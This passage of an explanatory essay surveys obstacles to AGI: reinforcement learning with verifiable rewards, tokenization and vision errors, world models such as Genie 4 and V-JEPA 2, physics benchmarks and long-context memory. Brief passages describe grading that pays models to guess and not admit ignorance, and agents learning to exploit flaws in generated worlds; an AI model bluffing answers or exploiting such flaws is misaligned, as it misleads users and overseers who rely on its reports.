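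In a widely used version of the method, training compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Over many problems, this strengthens habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as trying a small case first or going back after a dead end.

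Models improve most in mathematics and programming because checks there are exact and easy to run. These checks remain useful after training, when a model can produce a hundred proofs and Lean will discard the bad ones. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. Many tasks people want AGI to do have no such check. A researcher behind OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model told Scientific American that those tasks "won't be easy to judge as correct or not".

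AI progress is uneven even between two fields where results can be checked well. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, but scored 164 on Epoch's software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

Verifiable rewards explain models' success at proving theorems better than their failure to count the coffee mugs without steam. The correct count is 4, and a program can check that as easily as it can check an equation, so a lack of automatic checks can't be why models get such questions wrong.

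One likely reason is that training scores each attempt against its group's average. When all eight attempts succeed, each one equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. If a model solves a problem half the time, more than 99% of its groups contain both successes and failures. If it solves an easy question 97% of the time, only about 22% do, since 0.97⁸ is about 0.78. The training signal therefore fades when a model is good but not yet dependable. Some developers discard groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail to save computing power, and they have little commercial reason to fill a training set with questions their model nearly always gets right.

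### Familiar text and missing letters

Training data also covers the world unevenly. The internet holds thousands of copies of famous riddles with their solutions, but hardly any of the same riddles with one detail changed. In one old puzzle, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds him and only one of them. If someone asks about a farmer with just a goat, the answer is a single crossing. But text that begins like the famous puzzle nearly always continues with its long solution, so pre-training makes that continuation likely. To answer correctly, the model has to give enough weight to the few words that differ. Many of the trick questions that older models got wrong worked this way.

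Hassabis told Fry that when a model miscounts the letters in a word, it "may not be seeing each individual letter". Before text reaches the model, software splits it into pieces called tokens and replaces each one with a number. One of OpenAI's older systems splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model can't tell from the number for "berry" that the piece contains two r's, so it can only know this if it learned the spelling from other text. It can avoid the problem by writing the word out one letter at a time, which usually gives each letter its own token, or by running a line of code to count the letters.

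Images pose a similar problem that is harder to work around. A model typically receives a picture as a grid of patches, each converted into a list of numbers. If the conversion loses the faint steam above a mug, the model can't recover it by reasoning for longer. Kelly and colleagues' results fit this account. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text and symbols. The best models get about 3% of the questions wrong. If visual perception accounts for a similar share of their mistakes, then mistakes on everything else make up less than 1% of their answers.

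### Weak checking of its own work

Lean can check a model's proof, but for most other questions the model has to check its own answer, and Hassabis often says that models do this badly. In the December podcast, transcribed by Versolexis, he compared current models to a person having a bad day who says the first thing that comes to mind. He also said researchers didn't yet know how to use these models as reliably as they had used AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo used a trained network to suggest promising moves, then searched through their consequences before choosing one. Go's fixed rules and clear winner made this much easier.

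Even a mediocre check would help. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time, and checking its answers corrects half of its mistakes without spoiling any correct answers. Its accuracy would rise to 98.5%, and its chance of four correct answers in a row would rise from 88.5% to 94%. Voting could help even more, since the majority answer from three tries would be right about 99.7% of the time if mistakes are independent.

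Voting only corrects occasional slips, though. If a model gives the same wrong answer all three times, that answer wins the vote. Self-checking has the same limitation when it relies on the weights that produced the mistake. Training can also make the problem worse if the reward depends only on the final answer. A faulty argument that happens to end in the right number then gets full marks, so the model gets no training signal to find the fault. A proof checker is stricter because it rejects any invalid step.

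### Grading that rewards a guess

Some wrong answers are guesses by a model that should have said it didn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025) attributes much of this guessing to how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that says it doesn't know has none. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits when it doesn't know.

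A penalty changes the sums. Let *p* be the model's chance of being right, and let a wrong answer cost *c* points. The expected score for answering is

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, any chance at all is worth taking. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right; if it costs 3, the threshold is 75%, and if it costs 9, it is 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the threshold in their instructions. The same arithmetic applies to training. A verifiable reward of 1 or 0 with no credit for abstaining also pays the model to guess.

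Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures guessing with a set of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining, counting only those it did not answer correctly.

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are false. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. Suppose two models each face 100 questions. One gets 90 right and 5 wrong and declines 5, so its rate is 50%. The other gets 50 right and 5 wrong and declines 45, so its rate is 10%. Both gave five false answers, but the first was far more useful despite its higher rate.

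Training can also teach a model to decline to answer. On the hardest problem at the 2025 olympiad, OpenAI's model gave "no answer" rather than a plausible but wrong proof, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

### Separate faults or a missing part

These failures may be separate faults that more training will fix one at a time. Reworded school problems and trick questions give models much less trouble now than they did in 2024, which supports this view fairly well. Hassabis partly agrees, telling Fry after he explained models' trouble with letters and images that "each one of those can be fixed and then you can see what's left".

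In earlier remarks reported in The Hans India's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis said it shouldn't be so easy for an average person to "find a trivial flaw in the system". He argued that more data and computing power wouldn't be enough, and that reasoning, planning and memory needed strengthening. On this view, fixing individual failures leaves their cause in place. A person who miscounts a set of mugs can usually find the mistake when asked to look again, and can do the same in other tasks. If models lack that general ability, people will keep finding new failures after developers correct the known ones.

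A high score on a familiar test doesn't show whether a model has become more careful in general, because developers can train it on similar questions. A more informative experiment would train a model on some kinds of easy question and test it on others it hadn't been trained on. Improvement on both would suggest that it had become more careful in general. Google has made this somewhat easier to check by publishing only about a fifth of its exam questions. If scores rise on the public questions but not on the private ones, companies are fixing specific failures rather than making their models more careful in general.

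For text, the list of separate faults currently seems the better explanation, because models no longer fail many of the old examples and the remaining error rate is low. Images are a harder case because longer reasoning has helped so little. The missing part could still be fairly modest, such as a more detailed way of turning pictures into tokens, or it could be a proper understanding of what the pictures show.

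## Understanding the physical world

Much of what people understand about the physical world concerns change. Someone who sees a cup slide off a table expects it to speed up as it falls and to hit the floor instead of passing through it. They can usually also tell what caused the fall, such as a tug on the tablecloth, and what would have happened had they caught the cup. Understanding the physical world means working out cause and effect and predicting motion, contact and the results of one's own actions.

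Children understand much about the physical world without equations. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) lists four principles that people grasp early in life: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape, move along continuous paths and can't pass through one another. Psychologists test babies on these principles by showing them possible and impossible events and timing how long they look at each.

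### Why Hassabis thinks AGI needs it

Hassabis told Semafor in May that "an AGI is going to have to understand the physical world". His definition of AGI requires this because people can do it, but he also thinks AI can't learn it by reading. According to TeamDay's summary of the December podcast, he thinks language holds more knowledge about the world than expected, but still too little about spatial dynamics, intuitive physics and the experience of sensing and moving. For example, thousands of people have written about learning to ride a bicycle, but hardly any recorded how far they leaned in a turn.

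His idea of planning in images concerns the same kind of knowledge. Someone moving a sofa up a narrow staircase may picture turning it on its end before lifting anything. A system that planned this way would generate a short video of each option and choose the one that worked, although video uses far more tokens than text. Geometry software could solve the same problem without pictures, but someone would first have to take exact measurements of the sofa and the stairs.

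Hassabis has long been interested in world models. At 17 he was designing AI for simulation games such as *Theme Park*, and according to The Decoder, he has written that building world models was "always" DeepMind's plan for reaching AGI. He told Semafor, without giving results, that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, was testing models that would give its cars a kind of "imagination" for unpredictable or dangerous situations. This could be useful because a car may drive for years without meeting a particular hazard, such as a mattress that has fallen off a lorry.

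### Predicting every frame

Researchers are trying three main designs for world models, which differ in what they predict. A video generator produces a whole short clip from a prompt, often with a starting image. Many leading generators are diffusion models. In training, a program mixes random noise into a real clip and the model estimates what that noise was. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

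average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise the program added, ε̂ is the model's estimate, xₜ is the noisy clip, t is the amount of noise and c is the prompt. To make a new clip, the model starts with pure noise and removes it a little at a time.

This formula gives physics no special weight. A falling ball may cover only 1% of the picture, so a model that gets the grass and the shadows right but shows the ball falling at a constant speed can still have a low error. The model also learns only by watching. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, contrast this with children playing with toys, who can see what their own interventions cause. They consider it nearly impossible to separate correlation from causation without intervening. That may be too strong, since plenty of videos show people intervening, but a model can't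 choose which experiment to watch next.

Google presented Gemini Omni at I/O as a fun product that turns people's real videos into surreal ones, but Hassabis told Semafor that text-to-video models could be the key to general-purpose robots and to AGI.

### Predicting the next scene after an action

An interactive world model generates a scene while someone moves through it. After each step it takes in the user's action, such as a key press, and produces what comes next. The objective is close to a language model's next-token prediction, with actions added:

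P(next frame | earlier frames, actions so far)

DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) describes the model as autoregressive, meaning that each new frame depends on the ones it has already generated. Genie 3 produces 24 frames a second.

The weakness of this design is that mistakes feed into later frames. If each of the 1,440 frames in a minute had a one in a thousand chance of introducing a lasting mistake, only about 24% of one-minute sessions would be free of them. Early systems broke down much sooner. Willison (2024) described Oasis, an imitation of *Minecraft* that generated a new world whenever the player looked straight up or down. Genie 2, DeepMind's model from the same period, partly fixed this by keeping track of places that had gone out of view.

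Google launched Genie 4 in October 2026, with sound and more realistic movement. In *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds*, Gangwar (2026) reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. But Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives a limit of about one minute of continuous interaction, and DeepMind had described Genie 3 as consistent for "minutes", so it is hard to tell how much the duration has improved. Google lists short sessions and unreliable scenes with several agents among Genie 4's limits, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds* did for Genie 3. Google also lists objects that drift or change over time.

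Language models also guide Genie 4. When a user asks for a complicated event, Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks it into steps, monitors the scene as Genie generates it and adjusts the steps if the user intervenes. In a robotics demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan and passes each step to Genie 4 as a caption. This guidance makes the video more coherent, but it also makes it harder to claim that the world model predicts what will happen. If the caption describes a robot lifting a cup, Genie may well show the robot lifting it even where a real gripper would drop it.

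The same problem affects Hassabis's hope of training agents inside generated worlds. DeepMind has already put SIMA, its game-playing agent, into worlds made by Genie. These worlds could supply an almost unlimited variety of practice, but if objects in them sometimes pass through walls, an agent could learn to rely on that error.

### Predicting an abstract description

V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, doesn't generate a picture. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a video into lists of numbers that describe it. Another, the predictor, uses these to estimate the description of a part it hasn't received. The prediction error, as Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, write it, is

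S = d(p(f_C(x), a), f_T(x))

Here f_C(x) describes the visible part of video x, f_T(x) describes the part to be predicted, p is the predictor, a is an optional action, and d measures the distance between the prediction and the target. Training reduces S. A model of this kind doesn't have to predict unpredictable details, such as how every leaf on a tree will move in the wind, because its description can omit them.

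This freedom is also a risk, because an encoder that gave every video the same description would have zero error and be useless. To guard against this, V-JEPA 2 computes the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Even then, the description may leave out details that matter physically, and a large error doesn't necessarily mean that something impossible has happened.

Hristov and colleagues tested the second point with a simulated ball above either a solid platform or a hole. In each setting, the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the hole, so a model that understands solidity should have a larger error for stopping only over the hole. V-JEPA 2's average error was larger for stopping in both settings. The researchers then set an error cutoff above which an event would count as impossible and tested it on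 new scenes. This method classified 81% of clips correctly over the hole but only 27% on the platform, where guessing would get 50%.

They also tested three smaller models that take actions into account, on simple simulated tasks. All three had larger errors when given the wrong action, so they do use information about actions. Changing the colour of the scene also raised the error, though colour had no effect on the physics.

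### Measuring the physics of generated videos

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest recent test of video generators. Eight models each received a starting image and a prompt for each of 40 experiments, and made four videos per experiment. Software then tracked the objects in the videos and checked whether their movements followed the relevant physical law.

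Many of the checks use ratios because distances in a generated video can't be measured in metres. A ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed v reaches a height of v²/4g and lands v²/g away, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The height should therefore be a quarter of the distance, whatever v and g are.

| Experiment | Correct result | Best model | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected vessels | Water settles at the same level | 99.0 | 96.5 |
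| Two pendulums of different mass | Same period | 80.4 | 53.1 |
| Free fall | Distance grows with the square of time | 34.5 | 26.6 |
| Throw at 45 degrees | Height is a quarter of the distance | 39.0 | 17.7 |
| Collision of equal masses | Momentum is conserved | 26.1 | 15.2 |
| Floating ice with a stone inside melts | Water level falls | 15.0 | 3.4 |

Overall, Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.8 out of 100 and CogVideoX1.5 last with 18.8. The models do best when the result is a familiar still arrangement, such as level water, and badly when they have to time a movement correctly. The scores slightly overstate how well the models handle physics, because 15% of each score depends on whether the video is coherent. All the free-fall videos passed the coherence check, so their average of 26.6 corresponds to only about 14 to 17 out of 100 for physics.

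The measuring software seems sound, because it gave an average score of 97.5 to simple animations that Gao and colleagues had programmed to follow the laws. When comparing two of the models' videos, the software and a human rater agreed 52% of the time on which was more physically correct or whether they tied. Two human raters agreed only 57% of the time, which suggests these videos are hard to judge by eye.

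People would not score 100 on this exam either. Few could draw a falling ball frame by frame with the right spacing, and the melting ice question is a classic puzzle that confuses physics students. (The water level falls because the stone displaces more water while the ice holds it up than after it sinks.) The results show that these generators simulate physics poorly, which matters for robotics, but without scores for people, they don't show how far the models are from human understanding.

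*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), a corrected version of the Physics-IQ test, compares generated videos with real ones. It contains 66 experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. More than half concern solid objects, according to *GEOPHYS* (2026), and the rest cover fluids, light, heat and magnetism. The model receives a description and the last frame before the action, for instance a domino that has tipped but not yet touched the next one, and generates the following five seconds. The score depends on where, when and how strongly things move, and on how closely the pixels match. A score of 100 means the generated video matches the first take as closely as the second take does.

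Six models scored between 25 and 35. Part of this shortfall has little to do with physics. A single frame doesn't show how fast a ball is rolling, and a plausible video loses points if it differs from what happened in the laboratory. Clearer prompts also raised the score of OpenAI's Sora 2 from 15.7 to 26.5. With the less clear prompts, Sora 2's score had fallen from 40.6 in October 2025 to 15.7 in April 2026. Rädsch and colleagues checked the decline but didn't explain it, and OpenAI may have changed the product in the meantime.

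Neither test included a Google model, so they don't show how well Omni or Genie 4 would do.

### Telling possible events from impossible ones

IntPhys 2 avoids the problem of drawing because the model only has to judge videos. Bordes and colleagues made 1,416 clips with a game engine and grouped them in fours. In one group, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either changes course or goes straight on. Going straight on is impossible with the obstacle and normal without it, so a model can't succeed just by learning what impossible motion looks like.

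On the newer IntPhys test, people were right 96% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best language model in the 2025 tests, scored 56%, and V-JEPA 2 scored 58%. The original V-JEPA had scored 98% on the first IntPhys, which used much simpler scenes, but it scored only 54% on the new one, so what it had learned from the simpler scenes did not carry over to realistic ones with a moving camera.

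More recent work has examined the models' internal states. Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate possible from impossible clips using V-JEPA 2's internal representations, and it was right 57.9% of the time. The same method scored 49% with VideoMAE2, a model trained to fill in missing pixels. This seems to favour predicting abstract features rather than pixels. But *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that the internal states of ordinary video generators did about as well as those of V-JEPA-type models, with every model scoring between roughly 55% and 68% on each of the four principles. Generators seem to pick up some physical information without a training objective designed for it, even when their videos don't reflect it.

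The video models still score far below people. The language models' scores are much less informative now because they come from systems several generations old. Older models also failed reworded school problems that current ones solve easily, so Gemini 4 or GPT-6 could do much better on IntPhys 2 than their predecessors did.

### The orbit experiment

A model can also predict motion very accurately without learning why things move. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict where planets would go next, even in solar systems it had not seen. They compare this with the work of Johannes Kepler, who found that orbits are ellipses but couldn't explain why. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of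 the distance, and his law also covered many problems unrelated to orbits.

To find out whether the model had taken the same step, they trained it further on a small set of examples in which the correct output was the force on a planet. A model that already represented gravity should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its answers, they got a nonsensical law that changed depending on which data they used. They concluded that the model had learned rules of thumb that didn't generalise.

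In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the model treated neighbouring bins as no more related than two random words, and it never fully learned which bins were close together. Without a reliable map of space, a model can't calculate distances, so it can hardly discover a law that depends on them.

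Liu and colleagues made three changes. They used continuous coordinates instead of bins, and added noise to the training data so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also limited the model to the most recent positions, because Newton's law needs only two of them:

next position ≈ 2r − r₋₁ − GM(Δt)² r/|r|³

Here r is the planet's current position relative to the sun, r₋₁ is the previous one, Δt is the time between them and GM is the strength of the sun's gravity. When the model had a long history of positions, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. When the history was short, it developed an internal representation of the gravitational force.

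This is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without understanding the cause, and that its design affects which explanation it learns. But Liu and colleagues already knew that Newton's law depends only on the present state, and they built that knowledge into the model. A system facing unknown physics would have to work out how much of the past to ignore. The experiment also provides little evidence about large language models, whose training data includes Newton's law in thousands of textbooks. It is still uncertain whether they apply the law when they predict what will happen in a video.

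### From video to robots

Hassabis wants models that can act as well as judge clips correctly, and some researchers see video generators as a promising start. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 instructions for a range of visual tasks and had it generate an eight-second video of each solution, with no extra training. They argue that video models are becoming general problem solvers for vision, much as language models have become for text.

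The researchers' argument requires only that one capable model succeed some of the time, so they focus on Veo's best performance rather than its consistency. A language model also rewrites the prompt before Veo receives it, and the researchers acknowledge that on some tasks the solution probably came from the language model. They treat the two models as a single system, which is fair for judging a product but makes it hard to tell how much of a solution came from the video model.

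A robot in an unfamiliar home needs both good predictions and consistency. If clearing a kitchen takes 20 steps and the robot succeeds at each one 97% of the time, it will complete only 54% of attempts without a mistake. It can recover from some mistakes, such as dropping a spoon, but not from dropping a glass. In December 2025, Hassabis thought generated videos looked realistic but weren't physically accurate enough for robotics, according to TeamDay. Google says its robotics work with Genie 4 is exploring early applications and illustrates it with a simulated example, so the work is not yet evidence that the model makes real robots better at unfamiliar tasks.

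### Whether language models are the right base

LeCun, who left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, thinks the industry has chosen the wrong foundation. At Davos he argued that language models had succeeded "because language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). They can pass the bar exam, he said, but there are still no domestic robots or cars that can drive themselves anywhere. He can't imagine how an agent could be reliable without being able to predict the consequences of its actions, and he thinks the way to build a reliable one is to learn abstract predictions from video, as the V-JEPA models do.

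Like LeCun, Hassabis wants a world model, but he wants it to work alongside a language model. Genie 4 is a working example of his approach, in which Gemini plans events and Genie generates them. Both men have a commercial interest in their positions, since LeCun's company is building the alternative and Google has spent years working on combining the two kinds of model.

Others expect ordinary large models, trained on images and video as well as text, to learn enough physics without a separate component for it. At Davos, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said he expected AI to reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years, which would leave little time to develop a new foundation for AI. The best evidence for this view may be GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can't learn to predict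 consequences. But unlike a real environment such as a kitchen, the games are small and have exact rules.

There is also some rather weak evidence against this. *Beyond Static Vision* (2026) found that open models scored only 52% to 58% on a two-choice test of intuitive physics, and that in one model family, larger models did worse on another task. But most of the models tested were small, and letting them reason before answering helped.

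LeCun's argument is strongest against training on text alone, which the leading companies no longer do. His claim that language models can never be the base goes well beyond the evidence, especially since V-JEPA 2 has no clear lead over ordinary video generators on IntPhys 2. It is harder to choose between Hassabis and those who think a separate world model is unnecessary. Google has both a language model and a world model, so it could run a fair comparison by testing the same language model on physical tasks in unfamiliar places, with and without access to the world model.

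## Memory: what a model can hold and find again

Hassabis compares a model's context window to human working memory, which holds a phone number while someone dials it. He told Y Combinator in spring 2026 that people can keep about seven digits in mind, while a model's window holds a million or even ten million tokens. But he complained that developers try to store everything in the window, including unimportant or wrong information, an approach he called "pretty brute force".

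### What a full context window costs

Language models draw on the context window through a calculation called attention. For each token, every layer of the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The key works rather like the label on a file, and the value like its contents. To process a new token, the model compares that token's query with the key of every token so far. It then mixes their values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best:

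output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, where wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the number of entries in each list. The weights wᵢ add up to 1. In "Anna dropped the vase, and it broke", if the query for "it" matches the key for "vase" well, the layer adds information about the vase to its representation of "it". Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

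Each head makes about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a text of a million tokens. A text 1,000 times as long therefore needs a million times as many comparisons.

The software saves the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This key-value cache grows with the text:

storage in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

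The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Llama 3 70B, an open model Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and usually stores each number in 2 bytes. One token therefore takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, and a million tokens would take up 328 GB. The model's 70 billion weights take up only 140 GB. Users can share the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache.

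The leading companies don't publish these dimensions for their best models, so the calculation is only a rough guide to their costs. Prices are another guide. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so a full window of a million tokens costs $10, excluding output. An agent that reread it at each of 100 steps would cost $1,000 at that rate, although OpenAI prices cached tokens separately.

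A long context can also make information harder to find. Suppose one token matters and its match score is 10 higher than that of every other token. Among 1,000 tokens, it receives about 96% of the weight, because it counts about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as much as each of the others. Among a million tokens, it receives only about 2%. The lead would have to grow from 10 to about 17 to bring its weight back to 96%. Models can make sharper distinctions like this, but only with training.

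### How much video fits in a million tokens

Live video fills a window much faster than text. Hassabis told Y Combinator that if a system simply records all the tokens, a million of them is "only like 20 minutes", whereas an assistant that understood what was going on in someone's life might have to cover a month or two. His figure implies about 833 tokens a second. At that rate, a 30-day month of 16-hour days would need about 1.4 billion tokens, and their key-value cache would take up about 470 terabytes in a model with Llama's dimensions.

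Google publishes much lower rates for its Gemini models. By default, the software takes one frame a second and turns it into 66 tokens, then adds 32 tokens for the sound and a few for labels such as the time. At high resolution, a frame becomes 258 tokens.

| Setting | Tokens a second | Video in a million tokens | Tokens for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, default | about 100 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 173 million |
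| Gemini, high resolution | about 300 | 56 minutes | 518 million |
| Hassabis's remark | about 833 | 20 minutes | 1.4 billion |

At Google's rates, a million tokens hold roughly three to eight times as much video as Hassabis said. His figure fits high-resolution video at three frames a second, which uses 3 × 258 + 32 = 806 tokens a second and fills the window in about 21 minutes. He may have had a similar frame rate in mind, since Google warns that one frame a second can miss details of rapid motion. A glass takes about 0.4 seconds to fall off a table, so one frame could show it on the table and the next could show the pieces on the floor.

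His conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate. Even at Google's default setting, a month of video would fill 173 context windows of a million tokens each.

### Searching a store

The most common way round the limit is retrieval from a store outside the window. A typical system works like this:

1. Split the stored text into short chunks.
2. Use a model to turn each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks about similar things get similar lists.
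3. Turn the user's question into a list of numbers in the same way, and find the chunks whose lists are closest to it.
4. Put those chunks into the context window along with the question.

*UNREAL* (2026) includes a test that goes up to 100 million tokens, which is divided into chunks averaging 141 tokens for the retrieval methods. If a system fetches the best 20 chunks, the model reads fewer than 3,000 tokens instead of 100 million.

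If the search misses something, the model never receives it. Someone might mention in March that their father uses a wheelchair, then ask in October for a restaurant where the family can celebrate his birthday. The request has little in common with the earlier remark, so a search for similar text could easily miss the remark. Cutting a document into chunks also separates facts that make sense only together.

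Another approach is to have the model search the documents itself. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a small model that holds up to 10,000 documents in its key-value cache and writes the four-digit number of the one that best answers a question. The model can compare the question with every document directly, but the cache has to hold a million tokens for 10,000 documents of about 100 tokens each.

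Some Gemini models can now search a video in a similar way, loading only the frames, sound or transcript they need for a question. Google says this uses up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos and improves answer quality by about 7%. Those two figures come from different tests, as the trade publication PPC Land points out, and the test with the largest token saving had the smallest gain in accuracy. The saving is still useful, but the system has to store the whole recording.

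### Notes and summaries

An agent on a long job eventually fills its window with its own work. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes the session and continues in a new window that starts with the summary. Each round can lose details, such as why an attempted bug fix failed, and after a few rounds the model is summarizing summaries. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental alternative in Codex, its programming agent. The model keeps notes that carry over between windows, and it can search the old windows for anything the notes left out.

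Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games with undisclosed rules, give some idea of how much a model can lose by relying on notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. At the same effort, it scored 98.6% in a setup that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction when a session grew long. That setup also cost a third less.

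Astra invented a compact shorthand for its notes, which recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. But a player also needs to remember which theories it has ruled out and why, and a short note on the current position may omit that. The experiment can't show exactly what was missing, because the two setups differed in more than one way. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve the games with notes alone. People played without a notepad but had their own memories, so the harder condition isn't obviously the fairer one.

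### Compression and memory modules

Developers can also shrink the cache itself. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the 328 GB in the earlier example to 82 GB, but make the numbers less precise. A more drastic method discards the keys and values of tokens that have received little attention so far. This works until a later question depends on those tokens, for example when a user asks about a contract clause that had not come up before.

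Titans, a design that Google researchers published at the end of 2024, replaces part of the growing cache with a small network of fixed size. The network's weights change while the model reads, although the main model's weights stay the same. For each token, the network M receives the key k and tries to produce the value v. Its error is

loss = ‖M(k) − v‖²

and the software then updates the network in two steps:

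S_new = η S_old − θ ∇loss

M_new = (1 − α) M_old + S_new

The gradient ∇loss points in the direction that would increase the error fastest, so the minus sign moves M's weights the opposite way. The researchers treat the gradient's size as a measure of surprise, so an unexpected token changes the network much more than a predictable one. θ sets how strongly surprise counts, η sets how much of it carries over to the following tokens, and α sets how quickly old memories fade. Atlas, a 2025 successor, updates its memory using a stretch of recent tokens instead of only the latest one.

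Storage no longer grows with the text, but everything shares the same limited space, so new information can blur the old. The network also stores exact wording poorly. Surprise is only a rough guide to importance, since a random serial number is very surprising but usually worthless, while a dull sentence about a deadline may matter a lot.

*RPMem* (2026) trains a memory module that lasts from one session to the next. The researchers added it to five language models and tested how well they kept track of what users had told them. Accuracy was 6 to 20 percentage points higher than when the models had either no history or the full history in context, whichever did better. This suggests that a compact memory can be more useful than a complete record. But compact memory is particularly well suited to tracking someone's preferences, and the result may not carry over to tasks that need exact details.

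### Tests of long contexts

A widely reported test called MRCR measures whether a model can find the right passage among near-duplicates. In OpenAI's version, the model reads a long conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for pieces of writing. One request, such as "write a poem about tapirs", appears eight times, and the model has to reproduce a particular response to it, such as the sixth poem. The score measures how closely the model's reply matches the original text.

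In March 2026, scores on the eight-request version varied widely among models with million-token windows. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), an article on a personal website, lists 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 at between 512,000 and a million. The companies may have run the test differently, so the comparison is rough. By September, OpenAI's models scored much higher in that same range, with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 100% at between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens.

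This is rapid progress on a fairly narrow skill, because the question specifies exactly what to look for and the model only has to copy it. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several open models on contexts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Some did quite well on the basic tasks, but the paper reports that "the performance uniformly crashes" as the tasks get harder. All of these models are older than Astra, which may do much better. Still, the result shows that a text can fit in a model's context without the model being able to work with everything in it.

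### Tests across many sessions

Other tests spread the information over many conversations. *MemOnce* (2026), which presents a new memory design, describes several. LoCoMo has ten long dialogues of about 30 sessions each. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with a history of about 115,000 tokens, and includes facts that change and questions the model should decline to answer. PersonaMem-1M has 500 multiple-choice questions about a user's facts and preferences, which are spread over 32 sessions and about a million tokens.

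Longer context windows have made some of these tests outdated. A history of 115,000 tokens now fits easily into a leading model's window, so a model can pass LongMemEval without a separate memory. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) raises the limit to 115 million tokens and changes the subject from users to work. Its 451 questions test whether a system has learned what an experienced colleague would know about a set of websites, including how the usual procedures work and where they tend to go wrong.

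Answering questions about the past is easier to test than acting on it. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents on series of short tasks in customer support, computer operations and personal assistance. In a typical hard case, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund in one session and change the amount in another. The agent then has to issue the refund in a later session. The test software had already checked that this last session didn't contain the right amount, and it counted a success only if the agent took the correct action.

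| Memory | Success when a fact had changed | Cost of 1,000 easy support sessions |
|---|---|---|
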